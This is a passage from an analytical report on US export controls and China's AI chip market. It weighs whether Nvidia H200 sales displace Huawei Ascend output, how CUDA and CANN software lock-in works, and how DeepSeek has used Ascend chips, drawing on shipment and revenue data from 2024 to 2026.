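Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to controlled chips abroad in two steps. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that companies headquartered in China or Macau need a licence for these chips wherever they operate. A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by building its own data centre abroad, but could still rent computing power from a foreign owner.

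The department issued new rules on 16 November, a day before Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators of foreign data centres now have to consider who their customers are, even if no Chinese company owns any of the chips.

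If the rule works, an imported H200 can no longer replace a rented chip, because the rented chip is no longer available. If rentals made up all of the 30 percent in the earlier example, the gain from 100,000 H200s would rise from 50,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese firms would still be worse off than before the rule, but each H200 would add more to their total computing power.

The rule should also bring Huawei more orders. In the earlier shortage example, China could import 500,000 H200s before Huawei's output fell. If Chinese firms lost 100,000 H100-equivalents of rented computing power and tried to replace all of it with Ascends, Ascend orders would rise by about 200,000. China could then import 600,000 H200s without reducing Huawei's output. Closing the offshore route therefore lowers the displacement rate for moderate imports, at least until Huawei can meet the extra demand.

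The Chinese AI lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most direct evidence of what Nvidia computing power is worth to a Chinese developer while domestic output grows, and it implies that Moonshot doesn't expect Huawei's Ascend chips to make up for the loss quickly. But it is a company's forecast about a complete loss of access, and licences or weak enforcement could preserve some access.

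Nvidia's shipments also stopped, so Chinese developers lost much of their legal access to its best chips within a few days. There is no public evidence that the rule caused the halt. If both restrictions last, Beijing will have to choose between releasing whatever H200s are in Hong Kong and asking its developers to wait for Huawei's chips.

### Whether imports could help Huawei grow

The interim computing power from imported Nvidia chips might even lead Huawei to make more chips than it otherwise would have, in which case the displacement rate would be negative.

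Imported H200s could most plausibly increase Huawei's orders by raising demand for inference. A company trains a better model on H200s, more people use it, and the company buys Ascends to serve them. Popular models do seem to bring Huawei orders. ByteDance planned to spend 40 billion yuan on Ascends after a surge in the use of its AI services, and the price of the 950PR rose after DeepSeek released a model adapted to Huawei's chips. But ByteDance made its plan before it had received any H200s, and nobody has shown that imported H200s led to a later Ascend order.

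Extra orders can't raise Huawei's output while it is short of memory and other parts. The argument that H200 sales do Huawei no harm during a shortage therefore also implies that a boom in inference demand does it little immediate good. H200 sales and inference demand could affect production only later, by changing how much SMIC and CXMT invest.

Imports could also leave companies with more money for Ascends, because at list prices an H200 costs about 305,000 yuan less than the 950DTs needed to match it. A company that bought 75,000 H200s instead of the equivalent Ascends would save about 23 billion yuan, more than half of ByteDance's planned Ascend budget. Whether it would spend the savings on Huawei's chips is conjecture. It might well buy Nvidia's RTX cards instead, judging by the largest internet companies' orders for them.

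State budgets probably depend even less on imports. Beijing drafted its $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres in June 2026, when hardly any H200s had arrived, so it evidently didn't need Nvidia imports to justify spending on that scale.

The idea that imports would speed up chip design is the most speculative. Better AI models could help Huawei's engineers lay out circuits, find errors and write software for Ascend chips. But those engineers can already use existing models, so the imports would help only as far as another 100,000 H200s made the models better. Better designs wouldn't let SMIC buy an EUV machine, and they would do little to improve CXMT's yields, which matter more to Huawei's output at present.

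### Whether imports reduce the pressure to switch

The evidence for the opposite effect is better. ByteDance turned to Ascends after it lost access to the H20, which suggests that scarcity pushes companies to switch. Beijing evidently believes this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that Chinese leaders were blocking H200 purchases because "they're trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry", according to The Next Web. But Beijing's belief doesn't show how large the effect is.

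The damage to Huawei might appear first in the quality of its training chips. Limiting H200s to training protects Huawei's inference sales, but it also lets the most capable developers avoid training on Ascends. Huawei would then learn less about the faults that appear only when thousands of its chips work together for weeks. With only about 10,000 H200s each, large developers still have a strong reason to try Ascends for some training, but an allowance of 75,000 would weaken that reason much more.

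Imported chips also remain in use after the shortage ends. An H200 bought in 2026 might run for five years, and its owner could move it to inference once it was too slow for training leading models. If Huawei had spare capacity by 2029, each of those H200s could replace the purchase of about two Ascend 950s. Nvidia's revenue implies roughly 120,000 H200s, which could replace about 240,000 Ascends. That is 16 percent of Huawei's expected output in 2026 and probably a much smaller share of its output in 2029. The lost orders would also be spread over several years. A few million H200s would be a more serious problem for Huawei, because they could still be meeting demand when its new factories needed customers.

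## How software ties developers to Nvidia or to Huawei

Nvidia's sales could also hurt Huawei by drawing away developers who would otherwise find faults in CANN, Huawei's chip software. This lock-in version of the undercutting argument depends on who uses the chips and for what, so it applies even if Huawei sells every Ascend it makes.

### From PyTorch to the chip

Researchers usually write a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework that Meta developed. PyTorch breaks the model into operations, such as multiplying two matrices. For each operation, the AI chip runs a kernel, a small program that a compiler has translated into the chip's own instructions. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips use different instructions, so each needs its own kernels, even though PyTorch code can often move between them with few changes.

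CUDA and CANN fill the space between the framework and the chip:

| Layer | Purpose | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describing the model | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | MindSpore, or PyTorch through an adapter |
| Kernel language | Writing new kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Kernel library | Ready-made common operations | cuBLAS and others | CANN's operator libraries |
| Communication library | Moving data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |

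A standard model can run on ready-made kernels, but leading labs write their own, largely because chips lose so much time moving data to and from memory. Suppose three operations in a row each read a one-gigabyte array from memory and write it back. They move six gigabytes, which takes 1.5 milliseconds at the Ascend 950DT's 4 terabytes per second. A "fused" kernel that does all three steps reads and writes the array only once, so it needs 0.5 milliseconds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on the model it released that April, explains that the model's design would have produced hundreds of small PyTorch operations, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote fused kernels instead.

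### What it costs to switch

Writing those custom kernels is the most obvious work involved in changing chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on further training of the V4 models on Ascends, describes how engineers started from kernels in Triton, a language that several chipmakers support, and rewrote some of them for Huawei's hardware. They had to preserve each formula exactly, including the gradients that training relies on. They also had to decide which data to keep in the chip's small, fast memory, when to move the rest, and which number format to use at each step.

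Ascends also divide the work differently. Huawei's chips have separate cores for matrix arithmetic and for simpler operations on lists of numbers, and each kind can run its own code, according to the SemiAnalysis report *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). An engineer has to balance the work between them so that neither kind sits idle.

Debugging is harder to plan for. Jensen Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that developers want a computer they can trust, so that when something fails, the fault is probably in their own code. Nvidia's software doesn't always meet that standard. Shan and colleagues found that one of its programs for running models contained a kernel built for an internal width of 4,096, while the larger V4 model has a width of 7,168. Nvidia's engineers had removed the check that would have rejected the larger width. For more than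 a week, the program ran that model on default settings without an immediate crash and produced invalid output. Fewer people have used Huawei's CANN, so it probably has more undiscovered faults like this one.

Moving a program from Nvidia to Huawei is also harder because the two companies connect their chips differently. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that all of them can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei plans systems of up to 8,192 chips, and Epoch AI explains that it can't connect that many without a hierarchy, in which distant chips share links that may be congested. Software therefore has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. A program that already splits its work into groups of 72 may have to divide it differently.

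Staff also tie AI labs to Nvidia. Huang said Nvidia assigns an "insane" number of engineers to AI labs, and that a model often runs 1.5 to 3 times faster after those engineers have worked on it. A lab that leaves Nvidia loses that help and has to retrain its own staff.

Much of the cost of switching from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascends is fixed, so it adds proportionally more to a small buyer's spending. Suppose the switch takes 100 engineers six months, at a million yuan per engineer per year. That comes to 50 million yuan, or about 0.1 percent of the 40 billion yuan ByteDance planned to spend on Ascends in 2026. For a start-up buying 200 cards at 250,000 yuan each, the same switch would double the bill. Small companies should therefore find it much harder to switch than large ones, unless someone else publishes the code they need.

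### The case for keeping developers on CUDA

ITIF argues that switching platforms causes costly delays, so developers who have moved to another platform may not want to move back. It says that Nvidia's CUDA has a large collection of libraries and natively supports the popular frameworks, while Huawei's CANN natively supports the company's own framework, MindSpore. This somewhat overstates the difference, since Ascend users can also run PyTorch, but CUDA does have an advantage in libraries.

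Huang also pointed to Nvidia's installed base. He said several hundred million Nvidia processors are in use and every large cloud company has them, so software written for CUDA can run almost anywhere. He compared CUDA to the x86 and Arm processor designs, which have kept their users for decades because the software around them is "hard to replace". He said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek came out on Huawei chips first, because other countries would then adopt free Chinese models that ran best on Chinese chips.

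The difficulty of switching software also protects Huawei once a company has moved to its chips. If switching is hard, selling H200s in 2026 does little to win back developers who rewrote their kernels for Ascends in 2025. If it is easy, Nvidia can win those developers back but can't lock them in. The lock-in argument is strongest for companies that haven't yet moved. Huang conceded that export controls had already pushed China's AI industry towards its own chips, though he thought it was "not too late".

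### How users improve a chip

Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software lead to a feedback loop. When an AI lab tries to run a new kind of model on thousands of chips, it finds weak points in the kernels, the compiler, the way the software manages memory or splits the model, or the communication between chips. Nvidia fixes what it can in software and changes the design of its next chip to deal with the rest. The better chip then attracts the labs with the most demanding models, and they find the next set of problems.

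DeepSeek seems to have given Nvidia feedback on its chip design. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said on a podcast that Nvidia's Jensen Huang once visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice. According to Lee, Nvidia's chips had a bottleneck in moving data, and the engineers suggested design changes. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) retells the story in *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) and guesses that the visit took place around the release of DeepSeek's V3 model in 2024. The anecdote is second-hand, but it illustrates the kind of advice Huawei would gain from having DeepSeek as a user instead.

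Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could create a similar loop for Huawei. They are short of computing power, so they have reason to get more out of each chip. They also tend to publish their methods and want a strong domestic chip industry, so they may tell Huawei more about their models than secretive American labs would. But Epoch AI calls this loop "nascent", says CANN is years behind CUDA, and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

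The gain from better software can be as large as the gain from making more chips:

effective computing power = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation

Suppose feedback from demanding users would raise the average utilisation of Huawei's 2026 chips from 30 to 33 percent. China would gain as much computing power as if Huawei had made 10 percent more chips, or about 88,000 H100-equivalents. If H200 sales prevented that improvement, China would lose this gain even though Huawei had sold every chip it made. On paper, the loss would be almost three quarters of the computing power of the roughly 120,000 H200s that Nvidia's revenue can account for. It would be larger still because software updates also reach chips sold in earlier years. However, nobody has measured how much utilisation depends on feedback, and the three-point gain is only an assumption.

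This effect could begin with Nvidia sales far too small to hurt Huawei's. ByteDance had received about 10,000 Nvidia chips by August 2026, enough for the 90-day training run in the earlier example, so it could train an ambitious model without testing Huawei's chips.

### DeepSeek's attempts to use Ascend chips

DeepSeek's R2 is the best-known case of a lab returning to Nvidia. After DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, Chinese officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips. Persistent technical problems in training R2 on them led DeepSeek to train on Nvidia chips and keep Huawei's for inference, according to three Financial Times sources quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run on Ascend chips. Some analysts blamed unstable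 chips and slow connections between them, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports, while Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, pointed to the software.

Both supporters and opponents of Nvidia sales can cite this case. Because DeepSeek could return to Nvidia chips, Huawei lost the user best placed to debug its training software. Without those chips, DeepSeek might have persisted until Huawei fixed the faults, and R2 might have arrived even later. So Nvidia's chips probably both helped a Chinese lab and slowed the development of Huawei's CANN software. Huawei still learned something from the failure, since its engineers were there.

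Huawei has done much better with inference. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Shan and colleagues found that only CUDA and CANN supported it properly on the first day. A year earlier, only CUDA had worked on the first day for V3 and R1. According to AI Proem's *Part 2*, DeepSeek helped by giving Huawei and other Chinese companies early access to V4 while withholding it from American chipmakers. The release came close to Huang's "horrible outcome," but V4 also ran well on Nvidia's chips from the start.

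*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its programming tools on 30 September. On 1 December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, on Ascend chips, and said the code already handled large-scale user traffic. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网 [Ifeng], 2026) gives DeepSeek's figures for the 950DT. With an average input of 98,440 tokens (pieces of text), the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced 137.9 tokens per second for each user.

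The wait was short in large part because the system already had 97.2 percent of the input in its cache, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Still, these figures come from a working service, and they look commercially attractive. DeepSeek calculated revenue of 117.9 yuan per card per hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a card costing 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in about 88 days of constant use, not counting the costs of electricity, the rest of the server and staff.

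Training remains the harder task for Huawei's chips. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's largest V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text in pre-training, which usually takes far more computing power and many more chips working together. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole.

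DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on Ascends, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The plan emerged about four months after Beijing told DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. That allowance evidently didn't end DeepSeek's interest in training on Huawei's chips, although it may have been too small to offer a real choice. DeepSeek had also planned to train R2 on Ascends, so a finished V5 trained on them would be much better evidence than the plan.

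### How Huawei makes switching easier

Huawei has been making it easier for developers to leave CUDA. It began releasing CANN as open source in August 2025, so outside engineers can now read the code, find the cause of a fault and sometimes fix it without waiting for Huawei. This makes each user's feedback more valuable, but someone still has to run a demanding model on Ascends to discover the fault.

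The Ascend 950 also supports SIMT, the programming style CUDA uses, so engineers who know CUDA have less to learn. In SIMT, the programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the chip runs many threads at once on different data. The 950 supports SIMD too, in which one instruction acts on a whole block of numbers that the programmer has to arrange in advance. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Huawei Ascend 950 NPU Architecture Deep Dive* calls Huawei's software "CUDA-compatible". That is probably too generous if it means CUDA kernels will run well unchanged, because the 950's cores and memory still differ from Nvidia's.

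Tools that work with both companies' chips may matter more than either change. DeepSeek writes many kernels in TileLang, a language that lets engineers describe a calculation without specifying every detail of the hardware. A compiler then produces code for the chip. In September, DeepSeek added Ascend support to TileLang and other tools. A lab that uses TileLang still has to tune its kernels for each chip, but it doesn't have to rewrite them from scratch. This makes it easier to switch to Huawei and to return to Nvidia, so it weakens both companies' hold on developers.

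Concentrated engineering can close a software gap quickly, as AMD's experience shows. On V4's first day, AMD's MI355X chip could produce only one or two tokens per second per user. Shan and colleagues report that by day 26, AMD's engineers had increased the same chip's throughput more than a hundredfold, almost entirely by replacing generic PyTorch code with proper kernels. A gap of several years in software maturity may therefore matter much less for a single important model, if the chipmaker can assign enough good engineers to it.

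### Using both kinds of chip

Patel's main objection to Huang was that large labs don't commit to one platform. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Patel also pointed out that selling Teslas and iPhones to China had not stopped Chinese brands from succeeding there. Huang replied that changing computing platforms is much harder than changing cars, and that models tuned for Nvidia don't run better elsewhere.

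They are partly talking about different customers. Anthropic can maintain code for three platforms, while a small company in Hangzhou may barely manage one. But Beijing has favoured large developers for H200s, and they are the most able to use Ascends as well. Selling them H200s probably changes which work they run on Huawei's chips rather than whether they use those chips at all.

Inference is the easiest work to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Huawei's leadership decided on 28 January 2025 to get DeepSeek's models running on its cloud quickly, and the first large deployment followed within days, according to *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), from the financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). Training is harder to move because a small numerical error can build up over weeks and ruin the model. Huawei will therefore keep learning about inference whatever Nvidia sells, and the lock-in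 argument applies mainly to training.

Lock-in also requires customers to trust that supply will continue. If a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance each year that Washington or Beijing will cut off Nvidia's chips, it should expect a 66 percent chance of at least one cut-off in three years (1 − 0.7³). To be prudent, it would need a version of its software ready for Huawei's Ascend chips. Once it has paid for that version, it has covered most of the cost of switching and can leave Nvidia more easily, even if the cut-off never comes. A stable policy of selling H200s might have tied Chinese developers to CUDA more effectively than the alternation of bans and licences since 2025.

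### Measuring the effect

The most useful measure would be the share of new Chinese models that developers pre-train on Ascends, weighted by the computing power used to train each model. An unweighted count would give a small university model as much weight as V5. The figure is hard to compile because labs often keep their hardware secret. AI Proem notes that Huawei said its chips did part of the training for V4-Flash, while DeepSeek didn't disclose which chips it had used for V4.

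Release dates are easier to observe, but they also make it easier for chipmakers to overstate their support for a model. TrendForce (2026) reports that several Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to V4 on the day it came out, whereas Shan and colleagues credit only Nvidia and Huawei with proper support. AMD's chip also ran V4 that day, but too slowly for commercial use. A better test would measure how many days a chip takes to reach, say, 80 percent of the speed it eventually achieves with a new model. If Huawei's delay shrinks from one model to the next, CANN is catching up.

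Neither measure isolates the effect of Nvidia's sales. To do that, researchers would need to compare similar labs that received different numbers of H200s and see whether the labs with more H200s trained less on Ascends and reported fewer faults to Huawei. Huawei's chips are also changing, which would complicate even that comparison. If DeepSeek trains V5 on the 950DT, the reason could be Nvidia's absence, pressure from Beijing or a better Huawei chip.

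Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2027 or 2028, and they call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature". This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's view that Huawei's CANN software is years behind. They may disagree partly because Shan and Patel studied DeepSeek's work, and DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at programming close to the hardware. CANN may already be good enough for them but still too difficult for most other Chinese developers. Those other developers are also the ones H200 sales could most easily keep on CUDA, but Beijing has mostly steered them to domestic chips.

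## What happened to Huawei's sales as Nvidia's access changed

Nvidia's access to China changed three times between 2024 and 2026, so we can test the two arguments in one way by comparing Huawei's sales before and after each change. If Nvidia's sales hold Huawei back, Huawei's sales should have grown slowly while the H20 was freely available and faster once it was gone. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, the changes should have had little effect on how many Ascend chips it shipped.

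Huawei's sales grew fastest after Nvidia lost access, but Huawei also sold hundreds of thousands of chips while Nvidia could freely sell the H20 in China. Huawei's supply of parts, the demand for AI and Beijing's rules were all changing in the same months, so the comparison is much weaker evidence of Nvidia's effect than it appears.

### What the two companies sold

Analysts commonly estimate that Nvidia sold about one million H20 chips in 2024, which is compatible with Nvidia's accounts. Customers billed in China paid Nvidia $3.7 billion for all its products in the three months to July 2024, according to Fortune (2025), a rate of about $15 billion a year. Distributors were charging about 100,000 yuan for an H20 at the time, so a million would have cost buyers about $14 billion. Nvidia received less because distributors take a margin, but H20s must still have made up most of its Chinese sales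 unless it billed many of them elsewhere.

The April 2025 ban reduced Nvidia's revenue. H20 sales were $4 billion lower in the May to July quarter than in the previous one, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* (2025), and none of the remaining H20 revenue came from China, Fortune reports. In August, Colette Kress said the H20 could bring in up to $5 billion the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased. By November, Nvidia had earned a total of only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

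The most detailed unit counts come from IDC, a market research firm. In 2025, Nvidia shipped around 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million AI cards shipped in China, and Huawei shipped about 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

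These numbers also give a rough split of 2025 shipments by half-year. Nvidia must have shipped about 1.21 million cards in the first half (678,000 ÷ 0.56) and so about 990,000 in the second. If Huawei shipped between 300,000 and 350,000 in the first half, it shipped between 460,000 and 510,000 in the second.

Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, and the company expects about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders already received from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. There is no comparable figure for 2024. Dividing the 2025 revenue by IDC's count gives about $9,200 per chip. At that rate, Huawei's 2024 shipments, estimated at 200,000 to 507,000 chips, would be worth $1.8 billion to $4.7 billion. This is a rough guide, since $9,200 is well below what distributors charged for a 910B in 2024. Huawei may keep some of its chips for its own cloud business, which would lower the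 average revenue per chip.

| Period | Nvidia in China | Ascends shipped | Huawei's AI chip revenue | Market shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 on open sale, 2024 to April 2025 | About 1 million H20s in 2024; at least $4 billion of H20s in February–April 2025 | 200,000–507,000 in 2024 | Perhaps $1.8–4.7 billion in 2024 | Bernstein: Nvidia 66% in 2024 |
| US ban on the H20, April to July 2025 | No H20 revenue in May–July | 300,000–350,000 in January–June | No separate figure | No separate figure |
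| US permission, Chinese discouragement, July to December 2025 | About $50 million of licensed H20s by November; about 990,000 cards of all kinds in July–December | 460,000–510,000 in July–December | $7.5 billion in all of 2025 | All of 2025. IDC: Nvidia 55%, Huawei 20%. Bernstein: about 40% each |
| H200 permitted but barely delivered, December 2025 to November 2026 | At most $3.3 billion of licensed Hopper chips; 678,000 cards of all kinds in January–June | 572,000 in January–June; about 1.5 million expected in 2026 | $12 billion expected in 2026 | IDC: Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% in January–June. Bernstein's forecast for 2026: 8% and 50% |

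### Whether Nvidia's share fell to zero

Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before export controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In a podcast interview quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said the company had "now dropped to zero". IDC's figure for the first half of 2026 is 34 percent, probably because IDC and Huang are describing different markets.

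IDC did not say which products it counted in Nvidia's share, or whether they included advanced chips such as the B200 and B300, according to ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia can't legally sell those chips to China, so if IDC counted them, its total includes smuggled goods. The total may also include weaker cards that American rules allow. Huang's figure of zero is roughly right for licensed data-centre chips, from which Nvidia had earned almost nothing by mid-2026.

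Nvidia still kept many of its Chinese customers. It reported revenue of $12.4 billion from February to July 2026 from customers with headquarters in mainland China or Hong Kong, only 9 percent less than in the same months of 2025. From May to July alone, the figure was $7.9 billion, almost double that of a year earlier. These totals include gaming hardware and any chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad. When Nvidia could no longer supply them inside China, Chinese companies may therefore have met some of their demand with Nvidia chips abroad rather than with Huawei's chips.

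Bernstein, a brokerage, put Nvidia's and Huawei's market shares at about 40 percent each in 2025, while IDC gave Nvidia nearly three times Huawei's share. Much of the gap is probably due to different units, since IDC counts cards and Bernstein may have measured revenue. If Bernstein did use revenue, Huawei's $7.5 billion would imply a similar amount for Nvidia, which is plausible given that Nvidia sold at least $4 billion of H20s in one quarter.

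Sources also differ on what counts as an AI chip. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards in 2025, presumably because it included less powerful ones.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said around the end of September that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, although the company conceded that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). In IDC's count for the first half of the year, Nvidia was still about 100,000 cards ahead. Xu could be right about revenue or more recent months.

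Huawei made 6 percent of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or about 3 percent after adjusting for performance, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by The Wire China. DIGITIMES similarly forecasts that Chinese companies will have about 13 percent of the world market in 2026, with Huawei accounting for more than half of the Chinese total. World share is a poor measure of how much Nvidia displaces Huawei, because even if Nvidia's return reduced Huawei's sales by a fifth, Huawei's share would fall only from 6 percent to about 5.

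### How each period fits the two arguments

Huawei shipped as many as 507,000 Ascends in 2024, while the H20 was on open sale, and charged more for a 910B than distributors charged for an H20. If the undercutting argument is right, Huawei should have struggled to find customers during that time. Its sales also seem to have grown, from an average of at most about 250,000 per half-year in 2024 to more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025, a period in which the H20 was available slightly more than half the time. This growth is uncertain because the two figures come from different research firms. Huawei might also have sold even more without the H20.

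Both arguments imply that Huawei's orders should have risen after the H20 ban, because customers had lost their main alternative. Huawei's output should have risen only if the company had been short of customers. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, so the ban, which lasted about three months, was too short to show which argument is right.

Huawei's shipments then grew by 30 to 70 percent from the first half of 2025 to the second, faster than in the following six months. This is the best available evidence for the undercutting argument. But if the eight-month production estimate holds for 2025, a chip finished in July began as a wafer in November 2024, and one finished in early December began in early April. SMIC would have started nearly all of its dies for the chips shipped in the second half before Washington banned the H20. Huawei could have responded faster by packaging more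 of the dies it had stockpiled from TSMC, but only if it had memory to go with them.

Events in the same six months support the interim-compute argument's premise about Beijing. Washington had reopened the market, but by November Nvidia's licensed H20 sales totaled only about 1 percent of what Kress had thought possible in a single quarter.

In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by roughly another 310,000 from the previous half-year, while Huawei's rose by only 60,000 to 110,000. If a lack of customers had been holding Huawei back, its shipments should have risen much more. A shortage of parts and a change of product better explain the small increase. Huawei had sent out samples of the 950PR in January and expected full-scale shipments only in the second half.

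The quarter from August to October 2026 is the closest thing to a test of how H200 sales affect Huawei. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China that quarter, although its forecast had included no Chinese data-centre revenue. Those sales equal about 80 percent of what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in an average quarter of 2026. But Huawei raised the price of the 950DT sharply over the summer, which would have been difficult if the H200 were taking many of its customers.

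The test is imperfect because expensive memory was pushing up Huawei's prices and many of the H200s seem to have sat unused in Hong Kong. It was also short, because Nvidia stopped the shipments in November under new management that Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes as more cautious about China.

### What a simple calculation would give

Estimating the displacement rate directly from IDC's counts could be misleading. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 533,000 cards and Huawei's rose by 222,000 to 272,000. The table converts both changes into computing power, assuming all the lost Nvidia cards were H20s and all the added Huawei cards were Ascend 910Cs.

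| Measure | Lost with Nvidia's cards | Gained with Huawei's chips | Gain ÷ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 533,000 | 222,000–272,000 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Processing power (H100-equivalents) | 80,000 | 175,000–215,000 | 2.2–2.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 2.1 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.3–0.4 |

The ratio for processing power is so high because an H20 has only about a fifth as much processing power as a 910C. But the H20 has faster memory, which makes it at least as good for decode on paper, so a customer might buy one instead of a 910C. If Huawei then made one fewer chip, China would lose about five times as much processing power as it imported. The H200 could hardly cause a net loss, because each one has more processing power than a 910C. The undercutting argument is therefore stronger for the H20 than for the H200, provided that Huawei is short of customers.

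None of these ratios is a good estimate of the real displacement rate, because the calculation attributes all of Huawei's growth to Nvidia's decline. In the middle of an AI boom, Huawei's sales would probably have grown that year even if Nvidia's had not fallen.

### Why the comparison proves little

At least four things could have raised Huawei's shipments:

change in shipments = effect of Nvidia's absence + effect of more parts + effect of rising AI demand + effect of Beijing's rules

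Four periods give only three changes, and each change could have any mixture of the four causes, so nobody can separate the causes using the totals alone.

The supply of parts is the best-documented alternative explanation for Huawei's growth. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025, about 370,000 more than they expected it to make, if it had had enough memory for all the available logic dies. Extra orders from former H20 buyers therefore couldn't have raised its output much that year. Memory supply could also explain the timing of the growth. Samsung rushed shipments of high-bandwidth memory to China about four months before the H20 ban, so Huawei would probably have made more chips in 2025 whatever happened to Nvidia's access.

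In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped almost twice as many Ascend chips as Patel and colleagues thought Chinese-made HBM alone would support in the whole year. Huawei's growth therefore probably still depended on leftover foreign HBM and on the 950PR's slower memory.

Demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue rose 105 percent, from $80.2 billion in February–July 2025 to $164.3 billion in the same months of 2026, with almost nothing from licensed sales to China. Huawei expects a smaller increase in its AI chip revenue, 60 percent in 2026. Rising demand alone could therefore explain Huawei's growth, even if Nvidia's absence from China had no effect, although Huawei might have grown faster with more parts.

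Smaller Chinese chipmakers grew as well. Nine of the 11 that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026, and Moore Threads earned more revenue in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Global Times. This growth probably reflects a mix of rising demand, customers leaving Nvidia and government support.

Beijing's rules are the hardest factor to separate from Nvidia's absence. Khaleej Times reports that the central government began a new wave of spending on AI infrastructure in 2025, and that many of the computing centres local governments built came with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese". Beijing's pressure was also the main reason Nvidia sold so few H20s after July 2025. The same policy kept Nvidia out and sent buyers to Huawei. If Beijing had dropped it, Huawei would have faced more competition and lost some government-directed orders, so even a large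 fall in Huawei's sales wouldn't show how much was due to Nvidia.

Huawei has never had to compete without protection in a market with plentiful Nvidia chips, so the available data don't show how much business it would lose. The closest recent example is 2024, when Nvidia was selling the H20 in China, but that chip was deliberately weakened, and state-linked buyers already showed more interest in Huawei's 910B. The H200 is much better than the H20, and Chinese companies reportedly ordered about two million of them in January 2026. If Beijing had let in that many, Huawei might have lost far more business than in any period on record.

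A better test would compare different buyers in the same months. Suppose Beijing let private companies import H200s freely but kept state-funded data centres on domestic chips. Researchers could then calculate:

effect of H200 sales = growth in private buyers' Ascend orders − growth in state-funded buyers' Ascend orders

If private orders grew by 20 percent and state-funded orders by 50 percent, the estimated effect of the change in Nvidia's access would be 30 percentage points less growth in private orders. Rising demand and better Huawei chips would affect both groups, so their effects would largely cancel out in the comparison. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which wouldn't be true if the state started a new building programme. It also measures orders rather than output, and it needs sales data by customer, which Huawei doesn't publish.

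### What a study of earlier controls adds

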